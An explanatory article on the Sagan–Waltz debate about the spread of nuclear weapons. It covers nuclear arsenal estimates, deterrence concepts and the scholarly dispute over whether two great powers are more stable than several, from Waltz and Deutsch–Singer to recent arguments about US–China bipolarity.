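# Bipolarity, the Number of Nuclear-Armed States and the Sagan–Waltz Debate

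## The basic ideas and the states that have the bomb

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Since the early 1980s, political scientists have argued about what would happen if more states had them. Some expect fewer wars, because more governments would be too frightened to start one. Others expect a greater chance of nuclear war, because more governments and armies could start one on purpose or by mistake. The argument is usually named after its two best-known participants, Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013), an American theorist of international politics, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University.

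In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a 32-page paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, Waltz (1981) predicted that the world would someday hold "ten or twelve or eighteen" nuclear-armed states. As the subtitle, *More May Be Better*, suggests, he thought their slow spread was more to be welcomed than feared, because weapons this destructive make it plain to everybody how much damage a war would do. Sagan replied in 1994 with "The Perils of Proliferation", an article in *International Security*. He objected that military organizations run the weapons, and that their habits do not reliably produce the behaviour that Waltz's theory depends on.

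Sagan and Waltz then set out their cases in a joint book with the same main title as Waltz's paper. The first edition, *A Debate*, came out in 1995. The second, *A Debate Renewed*, is dated 2003. It added a chapter on India and Pakistan and passages on terrorism and missile defence, according to The National Interest's review, *Waltzing to Armageddon?* The third, *An Enduring Debate*, is dated 2013.

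### The nine states and their arsenals

The United States tested the first bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel secretly built a weapon in 1967 and has never acknowledged it. India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974. Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart around 1990.

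The order in which states got the bomb depends a little on what counts as having it. India probably had no deliverable weapon until the late 1980s, about when Pakistan got one. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes yearly estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals, ranks states by their first known test. It puts Israel last because there is no conclusive public evidence that Israel has held one (SIPRI 2026).

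Nine nuclear-armed states is far fewer than governments once feared. President John F. Kennedy told a news conference in March 1963 that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, according to Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*. He thought fifteen or twenty states might have the weapons in the 1970s, a fear that Pazzanese (2026), in *Deterring the next nuclear arms race*, credits with leading to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By 1975 there were at most seven, counting Israel and India. After the Indian test, the US Central Intelligence Agency still judged that ten more nations had the potential and the incentives to go nuclear, according to Bunk, a website on American history, but only three did.

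Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one, and ten that acquired deliverable weapons (today's nine and South Africa). Analysts disagree about why so many stopped. The speakers at the Harvard event that Pazzanese describes called the low number one of the "quiet successes" of non-proliferation policy. Waltz thought that American policy had done less than people supposed, and that most states able to build a bomb simply hesitated to enter what he called the nuclear military business.

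The small number of nuclear-armed states limits what anyone can learn from the record. Waltz counted seven in 1981, and the number has since grown by a net two. His prediction is about a world with perhaps twice as many, which nobody has yet observed.

The arsenals differ enormously in size. SIPRI (2026) estimates that the world held 12,187 warheads in January 2026:

| State | First test | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Retired | Total |
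|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 (as the USSR) | 1,796 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | – | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | – | 620 |
| Israel | none confirmed (weapon built 1967) | – | 90 | – | 90 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | – | 170 | – | 170 |
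| North Korea | 2006 | – | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The usable stockpile consists of deployed warheads, which are with missile and aircraft units, and warheads in storage. Russia, the United States and France also have retired warheads that they have yet to dismantle. Russia and the United States together own about 83 per cent of the usable warheads, so a newcomer with a few dozen would barely change the world total but would increase the number of owners by a ninth or more. Waltz called growth within existing arsenals "vertical proliferation" and used "spread" for the arrival of new owners, which is what he and Sagan disagree about.

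All these figures are estimates, and some are rough. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in the SIPRI chapter *World nuclear forces*, work largely from what outsiders can observe of each state's forces and from the plutonium and enriched uranium that each has probably produced. Until New START expired in February 2026, they also had the official American and Russian declarations that the treaty required. In March the commander of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, against their estimate of 4,400, a difference larger than India's whole arsenal.

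### Deterrence, first strikes and second strikes

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from acting by threatening punishment that outweighs its gain. Britain could not stop a large Russian missile attack, but its submarines could destroy Russian cities afterwards, and British governments count on that threat to prevent the attack. Defence instead discourages an attack by making it look unlikely to succeed. The Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built along its German border in the 1930s, gave Germany reason to expect that an attack there would fail with heavy losses, but it did not threaten Berlin.

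Waltz complains that people blur defence and deterrence when they say, for example, that a strong defence in Europe will deter a Russian attack. The distinction matters to him because a state that relies on the threat of punishment needs only to be able to hurt a stronger opponent, not defeat it, so a small and fairly poor country might hold off a much stronger one. He also separates deterrence from coercion, which uses a threat to make someone do something, as when Napoleon III threatened to bombard Tripoli unless the Turks gave way over the Holy Places in Palestine.

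A threat of punishment is unlikely to deter an enemy that can destroy the weapons before they are fired. A first strike is an attack meant to eliminate or cripple the other side's ability to retaliate. American planners worried about a Soviet first strike on missile silos and bomber bases. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike in large enough numbers to retaliate. Waltz cites an estimate that the United States would still have had about 6,400 warheads after the best possible Soviet attack in the mid-1980s, even if it came at the worst moment for the United States. A thousand submarine warheads, the load of about six boats, could destroy about three quarters of Soviet industrial targets.

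States usually rely on submarines to ensure that some of their nuclear weapons would survive an attack, because submarines are hard to find, but they need a lot of maintenance. Britain has four missile submarines. Kristensen and Korda report that, as refits have run late, the time a crew spends at sea has grown from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 in recent years.

States strike first for two different reasons, which are often confused in everyday speech. In a preventive war, a state attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no bomb and was years from being able to use one. In a preemptive strike, a state attacks because it believes its rival is about to attack. The textbook case is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, though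 historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack.

The difference matters because the two dangers need different remedies. Preemption is most tempting when both sides have vulnerable forces. If each could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, each has a reason to strike first for fear that the other will. Second-strike forces remove most of that reason, since the side that fires first would still suffer retaliation. But a state that is still building its first weapons has no such force to protect it, and a stronger neighbour may consider preventive war during those years.

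In *More Will Be Worse*, his chapter of the joint book, Sagan combines these ideas into three requirements for stable deterrence between two states. There must be no preventive war while one has the bomb and the other is still working on it. Both must develop forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. Neither arsenal can be prone to accidental or unauthorized use. Optimists about the spread of nuclear weapons expect new owners to meet these requirements because doing so is plainly in their interest, but Sagan doubts that interest is enough.

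His requirements apply to pairs of states, which the research literature calls "dyads". The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states. N states form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so nine states make 36 pairs, twelve make 66 and eighteen make 153. Most of these pairs have nothing to fight about. France and Pakistan, for example, are unlikely ever to threaten each other. Still, anyone who generalizes from the American–Soviet case is using one pair to draw conclusions about a great many others.

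### Three claims that need separating

Waltz makes three claims in his paper that readers often treat as one. He holds that a world with two great powers is more stable than a world with several, that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious, and that a slow increase in the number of nuclear-armed states means less war.

Waltz can favor fewer great powers and more nuclear-armed states without contradicting himself, because having the bomb does not make a state a pole. A pole is a great power whose total capabilities put it in the top rank; a bipolar world has two poles and a multipolar world three or more. For Waltz, a great power has to combine political, social, economic, military and geographic assets more effectively than other states can. In 1981 Britain, France and China all had nuclear weapons, but none of them was a pole in his sense. Neither was Japan, whose economy was then approaching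 the Soviet Union's in size. Waltz expected the number of nuclear-armed states to rise while the number of poles stayed at two, and he says outright that nobody need fear that the spread of nuclear weapons will make the world multipolar.

One can accept what Waltz says about bipolarity, reject the rest, and still regard the bomb as a menace in any hands. His argument about bipolarity rests on shifting alliances and on how easily states misjudge a coalition's strength. It would also apply, though less fully by his own account, to great powers with only conventional arms.

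The claim that nuclear weapons make governments cautious is also separate from the claims about the number of poles and the number of nuclear-armed states. Someone could think that fear of nuclear war kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting, and that the number of poles had nothing to do with it. Even if nuclear weapons do make governments cautious, it doesn't follow that more states should have them. Twenty careful governments would still run twenty sets of storage sites, alert procedures and chains of command, and each of them adds some chance of an accident or a theft. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, said at the event Pazzanese covered that he did not want a world with "20 or 30 fingers on the nuclear button", because somebody would be much more likely to press it, an argument that doesn't require any particular government to be reckless.

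More nuclear-armed states could mean less war even if the weapons did not make their owners cautious. A new owner might become no more careful than before, or even bolder, but the number of wars could still fall if neighbours without nuclear weapons stopped attacking it. One can also favour some spread because of which states are armed against each other, without caring about poles. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker, two political scientists whom Sagan quotes, supported spread to selected states that face nuclear-armed adversaries, on the ground that the chance of a conflict between two states turning nuclear falls to zero once every nation has the weapons.

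Bueno de Mesquita and Riker also consider a different outcome from Waltz, the chance that a conflict goes nuclear. Waltz is mostly concerned with whether wars start at all, and when he calls the decades after 1945 peaceful, he means that the major states fought no general war. The usual labels also refer to different outcomes. A proliferation optimist expects the spread of nuclear weapons to make war less likely, while a proliferation pessimist expects it to make nuclear use more likely. Both could be right if there were fewer wars but a larger chance that one of them would destroy several cities. Much would then depend on how many small wars would have to be avoided to justify the added risk of a very large one, which is a question about values as much as about deterrence.

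Waltz held all three claims, and he drew on the same stretch of history for the first two. He credited the absence of general war between 1945 and 1980 to the two biggest changes in the post-war world, the shift from several great powers to two and the introduction of nuclear weapons. These changes came within a few years of each other and lasted through the rest of the period, so either one alone, or both together, could explain the long peace. Finding out whether bipolarity contributed requires examining Waltz's reasons for thinking it did, or looking at times when the number of great powers was different.

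## Whether two great powers are steadier than several

Waltz (1964) first argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* that two great powers are steadier than several. At the time, most scholars of diplomacy thought that five or six powers kept a better balance, because any state that grew too strong would face a coalition of the others. Waltz restated his argument in his main theoretical book, *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and in the 1981 paper on the spread of nuclear weapons. By the 1990s, his view had become the usual one.

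### Waltz's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In a bipolar world each great power relies for its security mainly on its own strength. In a multipolar world great powers also need allies.
2. A state can judge its own strength against a single rival's more accurately than it can judge the strength and loyalty of coalitions.
3. With two great powers, each knows who threatens it and who will have to deal with trouble. With several, governments can be unsure of both.
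4. Uncertainty and miscalculation cause wars.
5. So great powers are less likely to fight when there are two of them than when there are three or more.

Waltz supports the premise about self-reliance with military spending figures for 1978. The Soviet Union accounted for more than 90 per cent of Warsaw Pact spending, and the United States for about 60 per cent of NATO's. West Germany came second in NATO with 11.5 per cent. On these numbers, NATO was in effect a set of American guarantees, and the United States could have lost an ally and still been able to defend itself. Waltz also thought the middle powers could not combine into a third pole, because several small nuclear forces do not add up to a large one, and no government will let another decide whether to use nuclear weapons when that decision may be suicidal.

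That last point applies only to nuclear weapons, and so does part of the evidence for self-reliance. Waltz says the superpowers relied on themselves almost entirely for long-range nuclear forces, largely for battlefield nuclear weapons, and only partly for conventional forces. His case for two great powers therefore depends partly on nuclear weapons, which makes it harder to separate what bipolarity and nuclear weapons each contributed to the peace.

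The summer of 1914 illustrates what he feared from alliances. In the account given in *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984), Germany could not risk losing Austria-Hungary, because it had enemies on two sides and no other ally it could count on. When Austria-Hungary quarrelled with Serbia over the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Germany gave it a "blank check". Austria-Hungary then made unreasonable demands, rejected a Serbian reply that conceded most of them, and prepared to invade. Russia mobilized to support Serbia, and Germany responded by launching its plan to defeat France before the Russian army was ready. German leaders were also unsure whether Britain would fight.

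In 1956 Britain and France seized the Suez Canal against American wishes, and the United States forced them to withdraw. It could do this because it did not need either of them for its own defence. Waltz thought this freedom to discipline allies was one of the main advantages of having only two great powers.

Failing to form an alliance can also lead to war. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, observes that many historians blame the First World War on two closely balanced coalitions, and that many blame the Second on the failure of some states to combine against an existing alliance. Both explanations fit his argument, since in each case governments misjudged what other states would do. But a theory that can explain one war by tight alliances and the next by missing ones should also let us predict which to expect.

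Waltz says that a multipolar world has too many powers for anyone to see clearly what is happening, and too few for anyone to be indifferent to it. The second condition would not hold in a world of fifty roughly equal states, where one defection would hardly matter. The danger he describes should therefore rise as the number of powers grows from two to a handful, then fall at some higher number that he does not specify.

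The most doubtful premise is that uncertainty causes wars. A government that cannot tell how many enemies it would face may risk going to war, as Germany did in 1914, or may decide against it. Waltz rejects the idea that uncertainty makes states cautious, but he offers little support beyond the historical examples.

But two powers with nobody else to worry about may worry about each other too much. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, described bipolarity as "a system of chronic overreaction". Waltz had conceded something like this in 1979, but argued that overreaction was the lesser evil because it costs money and leads to limited wars, while miscalculation among several powers can lead to a general war. Millions of people died in two of those limited wars, Korea and Vietnam.

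### Deutsch and Singer's case for more powers

Karl Deutsch of Yale and J. David Singer of the University of Michigan published the opposite argument in the same year, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). They set out to explain why the older view of the balance of power might be right. They defined stability broadly, calling a system stable if it is likely to avoid large-scale war, if most of its members are likely to survive, and if no single state is likely to dominate the rest.

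Their argument starts from the number of pairs of powers. More pairs mean more opportunities for powers to deal with each other, so their relations can become more varied. In a world of two camps, every dispute divides the same two sides, and each comes to see the other as an enemy on every issue. With more powers, an opponent on one issue can be an ally on another. Egypt and Saudi Arabia, for example, backed opposite sides in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s, but their shared hostility to Israel gave them some reason to get along. A third power can also mediate or offer a neutral place to talk.

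Deutsch and Singer then turn to attention. A government has only so much of it, and each additional power takes some. If a government divides its attention equally, each rival gets 1/(N−1):

| Great powers (N) | Pairs, N(N−1)/2 | Powers outside each pair, N−2 | Attention to each rival, 1/(N−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 25% |

Arms races should slow when states divide their attention among several rivals. In the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson's model, two rival states each add weapons in response to the other's. A government watching four rivals responds less strongly to any one of them, so the two sides' weapons build up more slowly.

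The argument also includes a minimum share of attention that a government must give a rival before their quarrel can escalate towards war. Suppose, for illustration, that this minimum is 30 per cent. With two powers, each gives the other all its attention, and with three, each gives each rival half, so war is possible in both cases. With five, each gives each rival only a quarter, so none of the ten pairs can reach the minimum.

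The result depends heavily on the assumption that states divide their attention equally among their rivals. Governments give most of their attention to whichever rival frightens them most. Germany before 1914, for example, did not spread its war planning evenly across Europe. A state with four rivals could devote 70 per cent of its attention to one and 10 per cent to each of the others, which would put its worst relationship well above the threshold.

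More great powers also means more pairs that could go to war. Five powers form ten pairs, so moving from two powers to five lowers the expected number of great-power wars only if the average risk per pair falls below a tenth of the original pair's risk. Cross-cutting ties and divided attention might reduce the risk that much, but the increase in pairs alone is no reason to expect it.

Deutsch and Singer said in a footnote that their claim did not account for any radical change in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons, or any increase of weapons of mass destruction "to very high levels". The spread of nuclear weapons to many powers could bring either. Another of their notes cites historical data showing that the number of Italian city states fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to ten in 1527, which counts against the view that a large number of powers will last.

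### Concentrated power and tight blocs

Waltz and the two advocates of multipolarity agree that when there are more great powers, each gets less attention from the others. Waltz expects this to lead to mistakes, while the other two expect it to keep relations calm. Wayman thought much of the remaining disagreement was about words, because "bipolar" can mean two different things.

Bipolarity can mean concentrated power, where two hostile states are so much stronger than the rest that they can defend themselves without allies, or tight blocs, where most states belong to one of two hostile camps. Either can exist without the other. During the Second World War nearly all the important states had joined one of two sides, but Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union needed each other to win. By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were still far stronger than any other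 state, although trade and politics had loosened their blocs. Waltz could therefore be right that concentrated power is safe even if Deutsch and Singer are right that tight blocs are dangerous.

Wayman tested this on the four to eight major powers that existed at any time from 1815 to 1965, using data from the Correlates of War Project, a large collection of statistics on wars and national capabilities. He measured the concentration of power and the alliance blocs about every five years and compared them with the wars of the following five. He measured the size of a war in nation-months, the sum of the months each country spent fighting. Concentration was the share of the major powers' capabilities that the top two held. To measure blocs, he counted the groups whose members all had defence pacts with one another, added the powers outside any group, and divided by the number of major powers.

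Across the whole period, the concentration of power had almost no correlation (0.01) with the tightness of alliances.

Wayman counted power as bipolar when the top two states had more than half of the total. Power was dispersed 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the major powers' wars began in those years, so dispersed power did not go with more wars. But three quarters of these wars were large, including both world wars, while three quarters of the wars that began under concentrated power were small. When blocs loosened in the twentieth century, less war tended to follow (a correlation of −0.56 between changes in looseness and changes in war). In the nineteenth century, more war tended to follow. Wayman suggested that rising hostility might have led nineteenth-century states both to leave alliances and to fight, but he had no data on hostility to test this.

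These findings support Waltz less than they appear to. If power was dispersed 34 per cent of the time, Wayman's cutoff classifies about a hundred of the 150 years as bipolar, and only twenty of those came after 1945. Wayman therefore counted as bipolar roughly eighty years that Waltz regarded as multipolar. The evidence suggests that wars stay smaller when the top two powers hold a large share of the capabilities, not that a world with only two great powers has fewer wars. Wayman called the analysis preliminary.

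Other counts gave different results. Haas (1970), in *International Subsystems*, concluded that bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars, though Wayman objected that Haas did not make clear whether he had classified historical systems as bipolar or multipolar by power or by alliances. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita counted clusters of states instead of great powers and found that the number of pairs of clusters correlated positively with the amount of war in the next five years (0.32), which counts against Deutsch and Singer. But his method gave a cluster of Finland and Mongolia in 1960 the same weight as NATO, and that cluster alone raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55.

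### Two great powers before the bomb

Most of the case for bipolarity rests on the Cold War. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, looked for older examples and treated Sparta and Athens as one bipolar system and Rome and Carthage as another. Sparta and Athens fought from 431 to 404 BC, when Athens surrendered. Rome and Carthage fought three wars between 264 and 146 BC, and Rome destroyed Carthage in the last.

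Copeland explains such wars by decline. A leading military power that expects to fall behind is tempted to fight while it can still win. If it has several rivals, defeating one may leave it too weak to resist the others. It does not face that risk with only one rival. Wikisum's *Copeland*, a set of graduate students' reading notes, lists this theory as "dynamic differentials". Waltz's premise is that each of two powers knows who threatens it, but if Copeland is right, each also knows whom to attack.

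It is debatable whether the Greek case counts. Wayman uses the same war as an example of multipolar power, because neither leader could do without its allies. Athens could not let Corinth capture the navy of Corcyra, an island friendly to Athens, and Sparta could not let Corinth be defeated, since it needed Corinthian wealth. Their position looks much more like that of the great powers in 1914 than that of the United States at Suez. On this reading, Sparta and Athens never had the self-reliance on which Waltz's argument depends, so their war does not refute it. Rome and Carthage are a harder case for Waltz, though the Mediterranean had other powers then too, including Macedon, which allied itself with Carthage in 215 BC.

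Even with that allowance, the ancient cases count against the view that having two great powers is enough to prevent a major war. Unlike Rome and Carthage, the Americans and Soviets had nuclear weapons.

### What the Cold War can and cannot settle

The effect of having two great powers is hard to separate from that of nuclear weapons, because very few periods differ in only one of the two. Before 1945 there were several great powers and no nuclear weapons. From 1949 to 1991 there were two great powers, both with nuclear weapons. Only the United States had the bomb in the four years between, but that period is too short to prove much. By Waltz's count, there has never been a world of several great powers that all had nuclear weapons. Other things also changed after 1945. For example, Europeans had just lived through two world wars, and many were less willing to fight a third.

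The years after 1991 are a partial test. Bipolarity ended, nuclear weapons remained, and the major powers still did not fight one another. This somewhat favours nuclear weapons as the explanation for peace. But the change left one great power, not several, and William Wohlforth, an American theorist of unipolarity, thinks unipolarity itself promotes peace because states are unlikely to misjudge who would win a war.

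The dates of the bipolar period are uncertain. Lebow (1994), in *The long peace, the end of the cold war*, criticized realists, who explain international politics by states' competition for power and security, for using and measuring bipolarity too loosely. Waltz's definition of a great power combines different assets without a rule for weighing them. In 1981 he put American output at about a quarter of the world's and Soviet output at about half that, so someone who judged power mainly by economic output could have called the world unipolar.

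Statistical indexes do not solve the problem. The most widely used one combines six indicators of population, economic strength and military strength. Lind (2024) points out in *Back to Bipolarity* that this index shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s and China near parity with the United States in the 1980s, which few experts would accept. The index comes from the same project as Wayman's data, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on his exact percentages.

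Waltz never said precisely how much bipolarity and nuclear weapons each contributed to peace. In 1981 he discussed bipolarity first and called nuclear weapons "the second force working for peace". In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz (2000) classed them as different kinds of change, because the number of great powers is part of the international system's structure, while nuclear weapons belong to the states within it. He thought the arrival of nuclear weapons was the greatest change of the second kind in modern history, perhaps in all history. He was comparing it with changes in transport, communication and weaponry, not with the move from several poles to two, so the remark doesn't rank nuclear weapons above bipolarity. He still held that competition grows more complicated with more than two great powers, for the same reasons he had given during the Cold War.

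John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, applied this reasoning to Europe. He credited its long peace to bipolarity, to the rough military equality of the two superpowers and to nuclear weapons. In his 1990 article *Back to the Future*, he predicted that if both superpowers withdrew, Europe would become multipolar again and more prone to major crises and war. He therefore argued, in a passage that Lebow quotes, that the West had "an interest in the continuation of the Cold War confrontation".

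Soviet forces left, but American forces stayed and NATO expanded, so the conditions for Mearsheimer's forecast were only half met. Germany, France and Britain have not fought or come close to it. Europe has had terrible wars, first in Yugoslavia in the 1990s and then in Ukraine, which Russia attacked in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022. Mearsheimer was closer to the truth than people who expected permanent peace. Still, the Yugoslav wars grew out of the collapse of a state, and Russia attacked a weaker neighbour that had no nuclear weapons. Neither conflict began with great powers misjudging one another's coalitions, the danger multipolarity is supposed to create.

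Lebow explained the calm in Western Europe differently. He thought the industrial democracies had formed a community of 26 countries, from Iceland to New Zealand, whose members no longer expected to fight each other. If he is right, the number of great powers in Western Europe would not have mattered much. The American presence makes this hard to test too, because Western European governments have had little need to act without American protection.

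### How many great powers there are now

China's rise has revived the debate about bipolarity. Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues that the world now has two great powers. She tests which simple measures reproduce a list of the great powers from 1820 to 1990 that historians and political scientists largely agree on. Gross domestic product (GDP) matches the list fairly well, as does GDP multiplied by GDP per person. GDP per person alone matches it poorly, because many rich countries have never been great powers.

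Her figures suggest that a challenger can have a much smaller economy than the leader. The middle half of the great powers on the list had economies between 17 and 45 per cent of the size of the leading state's, with a median of 27 per cent. The Soviet Union kept up the Cold War for decades with a GDP that peaked at about 44 per cent of America's. China is stronger than the Soviet Union ever was on most of her measures, so she thinks whether it will overtake the United States is beside the point. Japan and Germany have large enough economies to qualify but seem unlikely to build the necessary armed forces. India and Russia are near the economic threshold but spend far too little on their militaries.

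Lind lists six great powers for 1950 to 1990: the United States, the Soviet Union, China, France, Germany and Britain. By that standard, oddly, the Cold War was multipolar. She reduces the number of poles to two by adding a higher rank, the superpower, for states that are among the strongest in the world and have a large lead over the next in line. That rank is closer to what Waltz meant by a pole, but her percentages describe what qualifies a state as a great power. She acknowledges that scholars agree less about the period after 1950.

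Her main opponents look at the gap between the strongest state and the second strongest. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the United States has lost some of its lead over twenty years but remains well ahead of China. In *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023), they answer their critics, defining polarity as the distribution of the resources that states can use to pursue their aims. They conclude that the world is still closer to unipolar than to anything else, citing America's military, economy, technology firms and alliances. Joshua Shifrinson, in a response published by CISSM, a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland, agrees that the United States is the most powerful country but says that Brooks and Wohlforth's own indicators show unipolarity to be over.

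Much of this depends on the benchmark. A country with half the leader's resources is a distant second, but it can still be a formidable opponent in a long and dangerous contest. That ability matters more for Waltz's argument, which requires two powers that can each provide for their own defence and have no comparable rival elsewhere. The Soviet Union met that test without ever matching the American economy.

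Later work has not settled the dispute. Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, repeats that America and China are the only great powers, and Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, also describes a shift from American dominance to a Sino-American pair. Motin (2024) is among those who count Russia as a third. He notes that no earlier system in the modern era had exactly three great powers, so there is no record from which to judge how one would behave. Many politicians, including Emmanuel Macron and Vladimir Putin, call the world multipolar, but *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar*, in Foreign Policy, dismisses this as a myth.

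People who agree on the number of great powers can still disagree about whether to welcome it. The Lowy Institute's *Asia Has No Hegemon* presents bipolarity between the United States and China as good for Asia. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* questions whether multipolarity is more dangerous for the United States and recommends that American policy embrace multipolarity. Lind thinks the return of bipolarity explains why US–China relations have worsened, which sounds more like the overreaction Posen describes than the clear calculation Waltz describes.

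## Waltz's case for the slow spread of nuclear weapons

Waltz's case for the spread of nuclear weapons rests on how they affect any government considering war, whether it runs a superpower or a poor country with a few dozen bombs. He never settled how much bipolarity had contributed to the long peace, and his case doesn't require an answer.

By 1961, the French general Pierre Gallois had set out much of the case that Waltz later made. He thought leaders who all measured risk against annihilation would rarely misread one another. He also thought no state would invite its own destruction to avenge an ally, so allies needed their own weapons. But according to Woods (2002) in *Reflections on nuclear optimism*, Gallois expected some governments never to learn the lesson. Gallois wanted a control system that would let the United States block reckless use. Waltz left out the American veto and argued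 that practically any government would learn.

### Why a few warheads are enough

Waltz begins by arguing that war becomes less likely as the expected losses rise relative to the possible gains. He thinks very few nuclear weapons are enough to raise those losses above any gain a state could expect. He asks whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. Waltz calls estimates of the damage needed to deter a state, such as Robert McNamara's, absurdly high. McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, had defined "unacceptable damage" to the Soviet Union as the loss of a fifth to a quarter of its people and half to two thirds of its industry.

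Waltz also thought that the threat of retaliation could deter an attack even if retaliation was unlikely. A simple calculation, which is not in his paper, shows why. Suppose an attacker gains G if its victim does not retaliate and loses L if it does, and puts the probability of retaliation at p. By this estimate, the attacker gains on average only if (1−p)G is greater than pL, or p is less than G/(G+L). If the loss is twice the gain, the chance of retaliation must be less than one in three. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, the chance must be less than about one in a thousand.

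An old puzzle about deterrence is that retaliating after a nuclear attack might well be irrational. A country that has just lost several cities gains nothing by destroying the attacker's, and may lose the rest of its own if it tries. Waltz accepts this, but replies that no attacker can count on its victim to act rationally.

Waltz applies the same reasoning to China, whose force looked weak in the late 1970s. According to one 1979 estimate, China had 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful accuracy and 80 obsolete bombers, and the Soviet Union had located virtually all of them. Waltz argues that "virtually all" was not good enough, because no Soviet aim he could think of was worth the risk of losing Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, and possibly Moscow.

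Waltz thinks leaders can be deterred without careful calculation, as long as they dislike the prospect of catastrophe or are "sensitive to costs", a phrase he borrows from the Israeli strategist Shai Feldman. He applies the idea to Hitler, whom he considers a realistic calculator between 1936 and 1939 and therefore deterrable. Hitler in 1945 is a harder case, and Waltz gives two replies. He points out that Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early that year and nobody responded, and he argues that no country would press a nuclear-armed enemy to the point of total defeat. The second reply has the unwelcome implication that a nuclear-armed Hitler could have lost his war and kept Germany.

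The last premise is that small forces are easy to protect. Warheads are small and light, and Waltz observes that people who worry about terrorists hiding a bomb should expect that a state could hide one too. In 1962 the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee that it could destroy the rest. If a small state has ten hidden warheads and an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is about 35 per cent. Even if the chance for each warhead is 99 per cent, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one survives.

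The outcomes are independent only if the warheads are in different places. An attacker with good intelligence could destroy ten warheads together if they were all in one bunker. So the premise depends on what the owner's armed forces do with the weapons, as well as on how easy the weapons would be to hide.

### Why uncertainty can both cause and prevent war

Waltz blames uncertainty for wars in his case for two great powers, but in his case for nuclear weapons he argues that uncertainty about retaliation prevents war. The two views are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty.

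A government entering a conventional war is unsure whether it will win, but it can hope for victory and expects to survive a defeat. Waltz cites Japan, which attacked in 1941 even though it could succeed only through a series of possible but unlikely events: it would seize resources, Germany would defeat the Soviet Union, and a weary United States would accept a compromise in Asia. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1854 expecting an easy victory over Russia. New technology made such estimates even harder. When HMS Dreadnought appeared in 1906, its guns made older battleships obsolete, so earlier counts of rival fleets no longer showed their relative strength.

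In a nuclear war, a government is unsure whether its country will survive. A large error in estimating the damage changes little, because a leader who expects to lose two cities has the same reason to stay out of the war as one who expects to lose ten. A rival's better missile also doesn't make one's own missiles useless, since missiles don't have to fight each other.

Waltz (1990) restated the case in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, basing it on this contrast between conventional and nuclear weapons. He attacked two common beliefs, that deterrence is highly problematic and that its failure would mean Armageddon. In 1981 he had predicted that "a few judiciously delivered warheads" would probably sober everyone and bring rapid de-escalation.

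The two claims are in tension. Leaders avoid nuclear war because they fear that it could not be stopped. If they came to share Waltz's confidence that it would stop after a few warheads, they would fear a limited war less. Waltz answers that leaders can never know beforehand how much damage they would suffer, and that this uncertainty is enough to deter them. If so, however, his own prediction of rapid de-escalation is no more reliable than their predictions.

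### The conditions

Waltz does not say that any nuclear force will keep the peace. A deterrent force must meet three requirements:

- Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and launch one of its own.
- Its survival must not depend on firing early, in response to what may be a false alarm.
- Its weapons must not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use.

Sagan's three requirements, described earlier, include a ban on preventive war. Waltz handles that danger separately, because he thinks preventive strikes achieve little.

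The requirements can conflict, because scattering warheads around the country helps them survive but puts them in more hands. Waltz thought this was mainly a worry for big arsenals, and imagined a small state with, say, ten real weapons and ten dummies. Today even North Korea, which has the smallest arsenal, has well over ten weapons. Waltz expected new nuclear states to stop at "a modest sufficiency", because a state that only wants to deter does not need to match its rival warhead for warhead.

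Waltz thought nuclear deterrence worked best for territory that unambiguously belongs to the state making the threat. Israel's neighbours might still attack the land it occupied in 1967, because nobody would believe that Israel would commit national suicide to keep Hebron. This limit matters because hostile neighbours often quarrel over land that both claim.

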